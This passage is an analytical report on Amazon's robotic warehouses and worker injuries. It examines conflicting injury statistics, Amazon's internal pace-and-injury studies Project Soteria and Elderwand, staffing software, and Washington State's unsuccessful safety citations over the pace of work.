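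The posts don't come from a random sample of workers and aren't injury records, but they fit the injury results well. A job can leave someone less tired at the end of a shift and still wear out a shoulder over several months. But Cecilia Hoyos, who worked at Amazon's warehouse in DuPont, Washington, told Reveal that standing and repeating the same motions for ten hours was much harder on her body than walking.

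### What counts as serious

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a "serious" injury. Reveal counted every injury that led to days off work or job restrictions. The Strategic Organizing Center did the same, according to The Verge Today. Burtch and colleagues counted an injury as severe only if the worker missed work. They classed sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that led to lighter duties as non-severe.

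An invented example shows how the same injuries can support both headlines. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 3 days-away injuries and 4 restricted-duty injuries per 100 workers, and apply the changes that Burtch and colleagues found:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Traditional site | Robotic site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days away | 3.0 | 1.8 | −40% |
| Restricted duty | 4.0 | 7.1 | +77% |
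| Both together | 7.0 | 8.9 | +27% |

An academic counting only days-away cases would report a 40 percent fall in severe injuries, while a journalist counting both types of case would report a 27 percent rise in serious injuries.

But 27 percent is only half of the increase that Reveal and the union coalition found. The size of the combined change depends on how many of the traditional site's injuries were restricted-duty cases. If that share is s, then:

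combined change = 0.77 × s − 0.40 × (1 − s) = 1.17 × s − 0.40

The combined rate rises whenever s is above about 34 percent, so definitions can easily explain the opposite directions. For it to rise by 54 percent, s would have to be about 80 percent, which seems too high for those years. Amazon's vice president of public policy, Brian Huseman, wrote to members of Congress that the company did not create light-duty work to avoid recording lost time. Reveal showed that some warehouses began doing this in 2019, but if his description was roughly true of earlier years, days-away cases must have made up a substantial part of the total.

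Differences in definitions therefore probably explain why the results point in opposite directions, but not the whole gap between them. The rest could come from differences in the sites and years covered, or from how the academics adjusted for other influences. The injury categories may also not quite match, because "non-severe" could include injuries that needed medical treatment but no change of duties, and Reveal left those out.

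Amazon's "temporary light duty" programme is another reason to doubt the 40 percent figure. The company started it in 2019 for injured workers who could not do their normal jobs. Some tagged photos to train software, and others worked for charities. In an August email, the safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70 percent. Lost-time injuries fell that year, but Reveal found that restricted-duty injuries rose by just as much.

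If robotic sites used light duty more than traditional ones, their recorded rate of severe injuries would fall even if workers were hurt just as often and as badly. In the example, moving 1.2 cases per 100 workers from days away to restricted duty would produce the entire 40 percent fall, but less than half of the increase of 3.1 per 100 in restricted-duty cases. The evidence that robotic sites had more strain injuries is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had fewer severe ones. The programme began late in the period Burtch and colleagues studied, so it could account for only part of the fall unless some sites had done the same thing earlier.

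Neither definition is good enough alone. The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labour policy, used the broad definition in a 2023 letter to Amazon and called 95 percent of the company's nearly 39,000 warehouse injuries in 2022 serious. A category that broad hardly separates bad injuries from mild ones. The narrow definition leaves out an injury that puts a worker on light duty for two months because she can't lift her arm. Publishing the two rates separately would avoid both problems.

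### Other possible causes

Reveal compared warehouses that handle similar goods, but the union coalition may not have. Reveal puts the 2019 average for all Amazon fulfilment centres at 7.7 serious injuries per 100 workers. The coalition's rates are 7.9 for robotic sites and 5.1 for other sites. If these covered the same buildings, more than 90 percent of the workers would have had to be at robotic sites to produce an average of 7.7. The coalition's "other" sites therefore probably included different kinds of building, and some of the 54 percent gap between its rates may reflect different work.

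A large robotic site might also have stricter targets or fewer safety staff per worker. An internal Amazon report from August 2019 called safety staffing at robotic warehouses "critically low". The Prime Day test largely avoids this problem because a warehouse's size stays the same during the sale.

**Age.** Amazon's robotic warehouses were newer than its others, and a new warehouse has to train nearly everyone at once. If problems with opening a new warehouse were the main cause of the higher injury rates, the gap between robotic and other sites should have shrunk as the first robotic sites gained experience. Reveal found significantly higher rates at robotic sites in each of the four years it examined. However, Amazon kept opening sites in those years, so a firmer test would compare warehouses that had been open for the same length of time.

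Amazon has cited its large numbers of newly trained workers to explain its injury rates. This is plausible, because new workers have not learned to move safely at speed. But the robots may increase turnover. If the pace and boredom described on Reddit make people quit, their replacements' injuries are partly a result of how Amazon designed the job, and a study that adjusts for turnover would understate the harm.

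Amazon told senators that it began reporting every injury in 2016, whatever its severity, and that other companies under-report. This difference in reporting could make Amazon look worse than its competitors, but it can't easily explain a difference between Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses unless the robotic ones recorded injuries more carefully.

Some of Reveal's evidence also suggests that Amazon undercounted injuries. OSHA found that a New Jersey warehouse had left more than two dozen off its log in 2015. Medical staff at a Colorado clinic said their directors had pressed them to avoid treatment that would make an Amazon worker's injury recordable. The clinic's owner denied personally pressing staff. A former safety worker at the DuPont warehouse said managers promised pizza parties for shifts without injuries, which gave workers a reason not to report them. A strained wrist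 is easier to leave off a log than a broken leg, so the true number of strain injuries may be higher than any of these studies found.

Faster work remains the best explanation for the extra strain injuries because it fits the higher pick rates, the type of injury and the rise during sales. It is uncertain how much of the 77 percent it accounts for. To find out, researchers would need to compare individual workers' pick rates with their injuries, using records like those Amazon had for Projects Soteria and Elderwand, its internal studies of speed and injury.

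### Amazon's reply and its latest figures

Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the time it gives people to recover had inflated the numbers. The point about recovery time has some force for injuries that keep people away from work. The union coalition found that injured Amazon workers took about 62 days on average to recover, compared with 44 across the industry. Their injuries may have been worse, or Amazon may have given them more time off. But more time off would not explain why Amazon's robotic sites had higher injury rates than its other sites.

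Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2022 that "there are a lot of ways you can spin that data" and that special interest groups regularly skewed it. More recently, Amazon called the findings about robotic warehouses flawed and out of date, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026), a Ukrainian news article based on a BBC report.

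Amazon has published one comparison of its own, reporting that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15 percent fewer recordable injuries and 18 percent fewer lost-time injuries than its other sites. These figures conflict with the earlier studies, and different injury definitions don't explain the conflict, because recordable injuries include restricted-duty cases. Robotic warehouses may have become safer after 2020, or the non-robotic group may have included more sites that handle heavy goods. GeekWire noted that Amazon gave neither the number of sites in each group nor figures for earlier years, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

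Amazon's annual safety reports give company-wide changes since 2019. The figures below come from its response to a Senate report, as published by Amazon, its Amazon safety update for 2024, and the latest Amazon update, which covers 2025:

| Period | Operations covered | Recordable injury rate | Lost-time injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | United States | −28% | −75% |
| 2019–2024 | Worldwide | −34% | −65% |
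| 2019–2025 | Worldwide | −43% | −70% |
| 2019–2025 | US warehousing | −39% | −79% |

In every row, lost-time injuries fell much more than recordable ones. Amazon calls lost-time injuries "the most serious injuries", so by its own definition this is a great success. But part of the drop may come from giving injured workers light duty instead of time off. If 60 of every 100 recordable injuries in US warehousing led to time off in 2019, Amazon's figures imply that by 2025 there would be 61 recordable injuries for the same amount of work, about 13 of them with time off. Injuries without time off would have risen from 40 to 48. On these percentages, injuries without time off became more common if lost-time cases made up more than about half of the total in 2019.

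Outside figures suggest that light duty is now unusually common at Amazon. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found 5.1 light-duty injuries per 100 Amazon workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the warehouse industry, according to The Nation (2024). Amazon replied that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors file their injuries under different industry codes. Light duty can be good for workers, who keep their regular pay.

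The recordable injury rate in Amazon's US warehousing fell by 16 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the lost-time rate stayed flat. All of the improvement must therefore have come from injuries without time off, where the effects of pace are most likely to appear. Amazon also reports that its rate of musculoskeletal disorders has fallen by 43 percent in six years, although they still account for more than half of its recordable injuries.

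### Federal data and the choice of baseline

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) uses the injury data that Amazon and other employers filed with OSHA for 2024. On the broad definition, Amazon had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.0 at other warehouses. Amazon had 39 percent of the industry's workers and 56 percent of its serious injuries.

Amazon prefers to compare its injury rate with federal industry averages, but it is so large that its own injuries raise the average. Combining the coalition's figures for Amazon and other warehouses gives an industry average of about 4.1 serious injuries per 100 workers. Amazon's rate was 44 percent above that average and 97 percent above the rate at other warehouses. Amazon also raises the Bureau's warehousing average if the Bureau's survey sample reflects the company's share of the workforce.

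Amazon and its critics also measure changes in its injury rate from different years. In 2021, the company promised to halve the rate by 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Same Day Injury* found that three years later the rate had fallen by less than 2 percent, while Amazon reported a 28 percent fall in its US rate between 2019 and 2023. Both can be roughly right, because the rate was high in 2019. The center's figures for Amazon's warehouses were 6.6 injuries per 100 workers in 2020, 7.9 in 2021 and 6.9 in 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If the 2023 rate was far below the 2019 rate but close to the 2020 rate, most of the improvement came before Amazon made its promise.

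Amazon has reduced injuries substantially since 2019 but has still missed its own target. The coalition says the rate was more than 80 percent above the target in 2024. If the rate fell another 16 percent in 2025, as Amazon reports for US warehousing, it would still be at least 50 percent above the target.

These totals cover Amazon's whole network, so they don't show what the robots contributed. Amazon has also changed workstations, hired safety staff and introduced stretching breaks. At a robotic warehouse near Austin, Texas, software prompts workers to put heavy items on the middle shelves. Injuries at that site could fall because of this shelving even if the pace of work did as much harm as before.

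### What nobody has measured since 2020

The independent comparisons of robotic and traditional sites all use data from 2020 or earlier. Amazon now has more than a million robots, most of which carry shelves to workers. It planned to more than double its number of robotic arms during 2026.

Vulcan, one of the newer machines, is an arm that handles items on the top shelves and near the floor, which workers would otherwise need a ladder or an awkward posture to reach. That should prevent some back and shoulder injuries. It could also leave workers with only the middle shelves, which are more comfortable to reach but involve an even narrower range of movement. Whether strain rises or falls will depend largely on how many items per hour Amazon expects workers to handle.

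Amazon's latest safety update doesn't separate robotic from traditional sites or report work rates. Large warehouses already send OSHA their injury logs, so the most useful additional data would be the date each site received each type of robot and its pick rates before and after. Researchers could then track injuries at the same warehouse before and after the change, counting those that led to days away from work separately from those that led to restricted duty.

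Researchers would also need to follow workers who leave. A picker who quits with a sore shoulder and sees a doctor three months later may never appear in Amazon's injury log. Burtch and colleagues plan to study longer periods and other industries, but site-level injury rates alone would still leave out that worker. Linking employment records to medical records, as Umblijs and Østbakken did in Norway, could show whether a few years at a robotic workstation cause lasting damage.

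## Amazon's own studies of speed and injury

Outside researchers have mostly had to compare Amazon's warehouses using injury totals for each site. Amazon's own staff had records of individual workers' pick rates, write-ups and injuries, and several internal teams used such data from 2020 to 2022 to study whether the pace of work was injuring workers. Most public information about these studies comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on an 18-month investigation.

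The report is partisan. Staff for the committee's Democratic-led majority wrote it under the chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. In his letter opening the investigation, reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, Sanders had already called "unacceptable corporate greed" the only explanation for Amazon's failure to protect its workers.

The evidence is also incomplete. Amazon produced only 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no internal emails or messages. The committee's staff had to infer the earliest studies' recommendations from references in later ones. The passages they copied from Amazon's reports are good evidence of what its teams found and proposed, but weaker evidence of why managers rejected the proposals.

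### Project Soteria

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell 40 percent below their 2019 level. Amazon started Project Soteria to find out why and to keep the rate low. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, customer demand, the weight workers lifted, disciplinary write-ups and past injuries.

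Injuries correlated most strongly with the number of orders at a site, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted. These three tend to rise together when a warehouse is busy, so their effects are hard to separate.

The team also studied Amazon's automatic discipline for slow work. In jobs with numerical targets, software ranks workers by the number of items they handle and sends write-ups to the slowest 5 percent. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after the first write-up for speed and more than doubled after a second write-up or final warning. The team suspected that stress and fear of losing the job caused the increase.

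Another possible explanation is that the injury leads to the write-up. A worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, receive a write-up and report the injury a week later.

The pandemic provided a rough test. Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020, paused write-ups for slow work two weeks later, and allowed unlimited unpaid time off until the start of May. The Soteria team concluded that pausing the write-ups had helped reduce injuries. But the changes came close together, while the pandemic was changing much else about the work, so nobody can be confident how much each one contributed.

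For an average full-time employee, the team estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. It also warned that cutting the unpaid allowance from 40 hours to 26 would increase injury reports by 25 percent. The first estimate implies an increase of only about 16 percent for losing 14 hours, so the two are consistent only if unpaid hours matter more than other time off, or the last few hours matter most. Both estimates are for reported injuries, and someone with hours to spare might rest a sore back at home without reporting it. That would lower the count even if just as many people were in pain.

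The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause on disciplining workers over their speed and to give them more time off. The leaders rejected both requests. According to the team's August 2020 report, they wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery.

The team then proposed writing up the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent. Amazon told members of Congress that it used the 3 percent threshold when it resumed disciplining workers for being too slow in October 2020. The Senate HELP Committee's statement that Amazon provided no evidence of adopting any recommendation is therefore too strong. However, Amazon confirmed in 2024 that it had gone back to 5 percent.

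A rule that flags the slowest 5 percent of 1,000 pickers will flag 50 people even if everyone starts working 10 percent faster. In October 2020, Amazon wrote up only those flagged workers who also averaged less than half the expected rate. The committee's staff could not establish whether Amazon kept that condition.

### From fewer injuries to more picks

After the rejections, the Soteria team worked on a different problem. At first it had looked for policies that would reduce injuries. Let *r* be the number of items a worker picks per hour, *x* the other conditions, such as staffing and time off, and *p* the chance of an injury on a given day. The original task was roughly:

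minimise p(r, x)

By August 2020 the team was looking for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold, *p₀*. This is a constrained optimisation:

maximise r, subject to p(r, x) ≤ p₀

If Amazon hires more staff and the risk of injury falls, the lower risk is the result under the first task, but under the second Amazon can raise the pick rate until the risk is back at the threshold.

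A limit of this kind isn't wrong in itself, since the ISO limits on robots also allow a machine to run as fast as it can below a ceiling. But ISO based its ceiling on when people feel pain, and the Soteria team aimed to keep injuries at Amazon's existing level.

The team calculated that pickers at robotic warehouses could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon made seven other changes. These included full staffing (26 percent above the standard at the time), over 600 percent more unpaid time off, and dramatically more write-ups.

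The last condition is strange because the same report linked write-ups to a higher risk of injury. One possible reason is that an optimisation program uses any correlation in its model, causal or not. If warehouses with more write-ups happened to have fewer injuries for an unrelated reason, the program could recommend more write-ups even though they did not prevent injuries.

The proposed picking rate was 21 percent higher. If each worker's daily risk of injury stayed the same, injuries per item picked would fall by about 17 percent, so a company that used this measure could report an improvement even though its workers were no safer.

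The team did a similar calculation for packers but found the changes unworkable for three common packing jobs. The committee's staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted the rate of 341 and could not tell whether 282 and 341 were workers' actual speeds or the speeds managers expected. The figures show what the team was trying to achieve, but they do not prove that Amazon had a quota.

### Slower robots and the "frailty" explanation

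The Soteria team kept proposing ways to reduce injuries. From April to June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State tested moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50 percent. The average pick rate dropped from 300 an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered only one warehouse for three months, so the 50 percent drop may be partly due to chance. Still, productivity suffered much less than managers might have feared. Amazon says it has introduced some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence linking this to the trial.

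In 2022 the team proposed making the robots wait to leave a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between shelves, which often arrive at a station one straight after another. Suppose a picker handles 270 items an hour and takes three from each shelf, so that each shelf takes 40 seconds. Adding a ten-second gap would lower the rate by a fifth, to 216 items an hour, without anyone telling the picker to slow down.

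Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's head of workplace safety, had already asked another internal team, Core AI, to audit Soteria's work. Using data from May 2020 to March 2022, Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and those averaging 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those averaging 100.

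Core AI hypothesized that some workers had greater "frailty", which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that these workers also tended to work more slowly. The Senate HELP Committee treats this as blaming the workers. But frailty is an ordinary statistical term for differences in risk that the data do not explain, and such differences are a problem for any study that compares fast workers with slow ones.

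The same problem weakens Core AI's own conclusion. Suppose a strong picker handles 250 items an hour and has a 4 percent chance of injury in a year, while a weaker one handles 100 and has an 8 percent chance. Comparing them makes fast work look safer, but each might still be less likely to get hurt at a slower pace.

Core AI also acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time. It compared a worker's speed and injuries on the same day, so people who were slow because they were already hurt would make slow work look dangerous. A Pennsylvania worker told the committee that he could pick 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and only 55 several months after it. Core AI had no data on the rates managers expected, and it conceded in its report that workers with high targets might rush and have more injuries per item.

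Another Amazon group, the Business Intelligence team, examined figures from January 2017 to April 2022 and found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none at several other kinds of site. This fits the idea that robots which keep items coming make a fast pace more dangerous. But an Amazon witness criticised the analysis for not accounting for how long workers had been in the job, and robotic sites may have had more newcomers.

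Amazon could have tested the two explanations directly by slowing the robots at randomly chosen stations to lengthen the gaps between shelves, then comparing injuries there with injuries at other stations. Random selection would have spread frail and robust workers across both groups. Amazon halted Soteria's planned pilot on Core AI's recommendation.

Instead, Core AI proposed holding short health and safety meetings every two weeks, rather than every four, for workers in their first six months. Amazon concluded from a pilot that the change reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries. Workers told the committee that they could not lift the way the videos showed and still meet their rates.

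Amazon has repeatedly cited Core AI's work as its reason for disregarding Soteria. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, also testified in October 2023 that Soteria had not controlled for other influences or shown that pausing discipline caused injuries to fall. These criticisms are reasonable, but they can't explain why Amazon rejected the changes to discipline and time off. Amazon had rejected those changes on business grounds two years before Core AI's assessment, which covered only the proposal to slow the robots.

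### Project Elderwand's ceiling

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, looked for a safe number of picks per shift at robotic warehouses. Its team estimated the total compression on a picker's lower back and set a ceiling of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, the top of a range that began at 1,690. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some warehouses they could exceed 3,000.

The table converts the figures using nine working hours, because workers have two half-hour breaks.

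| Pace | Picks an hour | Picks a shift | Above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's ceiling | 216 | 1,940 | – |
| Average picker | 266 | 2,398 | 24% |
| Soteria's starting rate | 282 | 2,538 | 31% |
| Soteria's proposed rate | 341 | 3,069 | 58% |
| Target some pickers reported | 350 | 3,150 | 62% |

The Elderwand team estimated that keeping to the ceiling would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. That figure is doubtful because the team appears to have assumed that risk falls in exact proportion to picks. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1 percent reduction.

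Its own report contains a much lower estimate, that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every additional 100 picks in a shift. If these are relative increases, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by:

4.58 × 0.7 to 0.9 percent ≈ 3 to 4 percent

The risk would have to change by more than 4 percent per 100 picks to produce the 19.1 percent figure. The lower estimate may be too low if the team got it by comparing different workers, because people who can't tolerate fast picking tend to slow down or leave. It is also hard to reconcile with Soteria's model. By Elderwand's estimate, raising the rate from 282 to 341 would add only 4 to 5 percent to the risk, yet the Soteria team thought that offsetting the faster rate required full staffing and several times as much unpaid time off.

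The difference matters because, under the ceiling, Amazon would need about 24 percent more picking shifts to pick the same number of items. If each picker's risk per shift fell by only 3 to 4 percent, total injuries would rise by almost a fifth, because more people would be doing the work. If risk fell by 19.1 percent, the total would stay the same. Individual pickers would be safer in both cases, but the ceiling would reduce total injuries only if risk climbs more steeply at high numbers of picks. Ergonomists have good reason to expect this, since tired muscles protect the back less well, but neither of Elderwand's estimates accounts for it.

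The Elderwand report also argues that rotating workers between jobs only spreads the risk among more people, whereas limiting repetition reduces the number of motions each person performs. But rotation can also reduce that number. A picker working at the average pace who spends a quarter of the shift on another job makes about 1,800 picks, which is below the ceiling. The other job has to use different muscles, though, and packing may not.

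### Why Amazon dropped the enforced breaks

The Elderwand team planned to enforce the ceiling through Mind & Body Moments, a program Amazon already had. Once an hour, it displayed a message at workstations suggesting 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises. By 2021, Amazon had approved the program for more than 450 sites in 12 countries. According to the Elderwand report, it had not been shown to reduce recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

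This may be because nine 30-second breaks would spare an average picker about 20 of the 2,398 picks in a shift. Limiting that picker to 1,940 picks would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes of extra rest per shift, or 11 minutes in every working hour.

In the new version, the software would track each worker's pace. If someone was on course to exceed 1,940 picks, it would display an instruction to take a break and assign no more items until the break was over. The team also considered a message encouraging workers to slow down.

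The team warned that launching the system at 25 sites at once could have a "huge operational impact", so it recommended a smaller "pre-pilot". The pre-pilot would measure disruption to operations, workers and customers, but would be too small to measure any effect on injuries.

Amazon's lawyers told the committee in May 2024 that the pre-pilot had shown the suggested microbreaks were not effective. In October they said the tool itself had not worked effectively, citing testimony that the software could not enforce the upper limit because of how it sampled people's work. This more specific explanation is a sensible reason to abandon the software, but not the upper limit, which Amazon could have worked toward by lowering expected rates or spacing out the robots. Amazon said only that it had chosen "other means of reducing ergonomic risk".

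The Senate HELP Committee concludes that productivity took priority over safety. The documents support this better for Soteria, where the team recorded its leaders' concern about productivity, than for Elderwand, where no internal record of the decision is public. Amazon's senior ergonomics manager testified that safety projects did not need to earn a return on investment to be approved. But the success of this pre-pilot depended on how much it disrupted operations, and a project can fail that test without anyone calculating its return.

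The Elderwand report is undated. Senate HELP Committee staff place the study around 2021, but the report describes a pre-pilot due to begin in August 2022. The study came up in Amazon's appeal against safety citations in Washington State, where Amazon's lawyers objected to it as irrelevant hearsay. According to the committee's transcript, the judge admitted it but doubted that it would be useful.

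### Software that moves workers every few minutes

Amazon is now testing software that decides where warehouse employees work. Business Insider reported in June 2026 that a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing checks staffing about every three minutes and flags people to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Amazon's internal documents project savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The hours equal roughly 3,500 full-time jobs, and the projected savings appear to be mainly labour costs, since they work out to about $28 an hour. Amazon called the numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

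A second Business Insider report, in July, described managers resisting the software. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), some kept more people in their areas than it recommended, and Amazon complained in its documents of "hidden" hours and loopholes. Soon after Amazon first tested automatic enforcement, one manager asked to have it switched off, and within minutes a product manager agreed to do so temporarily.

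Managers complained that the software overreacted to short dips in package volume, took people away from urgent work and left some employees unable to receive new tasks while systems synchronised. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) recounts that one manager asked whether the software knew that a large, strong worker was better at "chasing" than a 67-year-old weighing under 100 pounds. Core AI raised the same issue of individual differences. A program that ignored these differences could send workers to jobs beyond their strength, and one that used them only to increase output could give the strongest workers all the heaviest jobs.

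Amazon called for tighter control in its planning documents, one of which reads, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon also argued in the documents that it could not measure the algorithm's accuracy while managers kept overriding it. That is a fair point about testing, but managers may also be correcting the algorithm's mistakes. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026) notes that the planned controls would reduce managers' ability to intervene.

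Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July story was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document and feedback from a few managers. The case of the manager who got enforcement switched off gives some support to Amazon's account of the pilot, but not to its account of where the project was heading.

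The reported results cover staffing and labour hours, not injuries. The software could make the work safer if it moved pickers to a different job before they became tired, as in the 2021 rotation trial. It could also remove the slack that gave workers time to recover in spring 2020. A program that minimises labour hours does not account for safety unless its designers add a limit, such as a maximum number of picks per person per shift. That limit would require an accurate count of each person's picks, which Amazon already uses to rank workers for speed write-ups.

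## Legal limits on the pace of warehouse work

US federal law does not require warehouse operators to set a maximum number of picks per shift. Engineers can look up how hard a robot may press on a worker's hand, but inspectors have no comparable limit for how many items a worker may pick in an hour. To act against a dangerous pace, regulators must prove in each case that the work injures people and that the employer could feasibly make it safer. Washington State tried to do this in a case against Amazon and lost.

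### The repealed rule and the general duty clause

OSHA issued a national ergonomics standard in late 2000. President George W. Bush signed its repeal four months later, as Barab (2022), a former OSHA official, recounts. Congress had passed the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars OSHA from issuing a substantially similar standard unless a new law allows it. Washington State also had an ergonomics rule, but its voters repealed it about two and a half years later.

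OSHA now handles ergonomics under the general duty clause of its founding law, as Brugger (2023) explains in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*. The clause requires employers to remove recognised hazards, and OSHA also applies it to robots and driverless vehicles. In a strain case, OSHA must prove, among other things, that the job is likely to cause serious harm and that a feasible change would remove or materially reduce the hazard.

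It is especially hard to prove that a further change would help if the employer has already made some improvements. OSHA's *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), which ended a federal case against Amazon, acknowledges that the agency would then have to show that further measures would materially reduce the hazard beyond what the company had done. A numerical limit is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure the speed and compare it with the limit without having to show that anyone got hurt.

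Ergonomists have formulas that account for the difference between picking up a pen every ten seconds and lifting a television that often, which makes a single limit for all warehouse work crude. The NIOSH lifting equation starts from 23 kilograms for an ideal lift and reduces the weight for long reaches, twisting, poor grips and frequent lifting. For someone who lifts for most of an eight-hour day in otherwise ideal conditions, the recommended maximum is about 17 kilograms at one lift a minute, 10 kilograms at four lifts a minute and 4 kilograms at eight. The equation is only advice, so exceeding its limits is not in itself illegal.

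### The inspection at Kent

Washington State enforces workplace safety itself, under a state version of the general duty clause. In 2021 its Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) cited an Amazon warehouse in DuPont partly for its pace of work. According to testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, no federal or state safety agency had previously treated pace itself as a violation.

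That September, after a worker complained, the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) began inspecting another Amazon warehouse, in Kent. L&I's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) reports that its inspectors and three outside experts found serious hazards in ten of the 12 processes they evaluated. The department's *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2022) lists each of the ten separately, including picking, packing and unloading trailers. An eleventh item, on pace, alleges "a direct connection" between musculoskeletal disorders and Amazon's systems for monitoring and disciplining workers. L&I called the violations wilful because it had cited Amazon for similar hazards before, but the penalty for all eleven was only $60,000.

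*Declaration of Richard Goggins* (Goggins, 2022), by L&I's lead ergonomist, sets out much of the state's evidence. Goggins noticed at once that people at Kent worked faster than those at DuPont, although they handled smaller and lighter items. His team assessed lifting with the NIOSH equation, and hand work with a limit that combines how often a hand moves with how hard it grips. Most of the jobs the team had picked out as risky reached hazardous levels. Amazon had refused to hand over most of its ergonomic evaluations, but the one it provided rated picking as high risk for the shoulder, elbow, hand and wrist.

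Workers at Kent had 119 musculoskeletal disorders in 2021, which led to 4,644 lost days of work, an average of 39 days each. Insurance Journal reported that about 40 percent of the workers inspectors surveyed had been in pain during the previous week, and that two-thirds of those had taken medication for it. The survey is weaker evidence than the injury count, because pain has many causes and workers with complaints may have been more willing to answer.

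Goggins also said that Amazon had tried a height-adjustable platform that let workers unload trailers with less bending and reaching. But people on the platform lifted much faster than people using a step stool, and its small size made them twist more, so their risk of back injury rose. He thought a larger platform and a more reasonable pace would solve the problem.

In its citation, L&I suggested vacuum lifts, adjustable platforms, job rotation, scheduled rest and a pace for each process based on ergonomic analysis. Amazon could choose other measures if they reduced the risk as much. L&I did not specify a maximum rate for any job, and Goggins said it had never asked Amazon to recalculate the algorithms that determine the required pace. While the appeal was pending, he would have accepted a written promise that Amazon would not discipline Kent's workers for missing their rates.

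### Why the state lost

Amazon appealed, and objected to making changes before the state had proved its case. In a passage Goggins quotes, the company called the proposals "a fundamental redesign and retrofit" of a warehouse of about 1.1 million square feet. It also said that injury rates at Kent had fallen substantially over five years and that L&I had copied suggestions from the DuPont citation without checking whether they suited Kent. Goggins replied that the rate of musculoskeletal disorders had gone up and down with no steady decline. He conceded that one suggestion, for moving goods between pallets, was a mistake because nobody had analysed that job at Kent.

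In the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement*, the state's lawyers pointed out that Amazon had promised a year earlier to introduce fixes it was testing elsewhere. They argued that if Amazon had introduced them at Kent, it would have submitted sworn statements saying so. Amazon also sued in federal court, arguing that having to make the changes during its appeal violated its right to due process. A judge ruled against it in March 2023, according to GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023).

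The main hearing lasted about a year and covered four citations at three sites: Kent, DuPont and a delivery station in Sumner. In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer of the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, the state body that hears such cases, dismissed all four. Press reports of the decision give three main reasons:

- Amazon had "a robust safety and health program" and explained its policies to employees, according to The Washington Post's *Judge in Washington state dismisses safety violation allegations at Amazon*.
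- L&I had not persuaded him that the high injury rates came from the specific jobs it had cited, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).
- L&I had not shown that there were economically and technically feasible ways to reduce the hazards materially beyond what Amazon had already done, the Post reported.

The first reason is the least convincing answer to the charge about pace, because training in safe lifting is of little use to someone who has no time to lift safely. L&I made this argument in a separate citation about delivery drivers in Sumner. It found that the pace made it "impractical for workers to follow Amazon's safety training", according to The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*.

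The second reason is stronger. The total of 119 injuries shows that people were getting hurt at Kent, but not how many of them were pickers or how fast they had been working. Amazon's own Project Soteria had that kind of data. The Elderwand study was part of the evidence at the hearing, but the judge doubted its usefulness.

L&I's flexibility about the pace of work may have weakened its case on feasibility. Slowing down is technically easy, but it costs money, and the cost depends on how much slower the work has to be. A judge can weigh the cost of a proposed cut from 300 picks an hour to 220 against the expected fall in injuries, but this is much harder when the pace is to be worked out later.

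Amazon said the judge had found too little evidence that its pace of work was hazardous. Because the state had the burden of proof, such a finding does not show that the pace was safe.

According to The Bend Bulletin, L&I asked the full board to review the decision, arguing that none of its earlier cases had involved injuries on a comparable scale. The board refused in October 2024 without giving reasons. L&I then planned to appeal to a superior court, but no ruling appears to have been reported. The decision is a serious setback for regulators, though it has limited weight as precedent. The Washington Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals did not include it in its *2024 significant decisions*, and the board says that decisions it has not identified as significant should not be cited as if they were.

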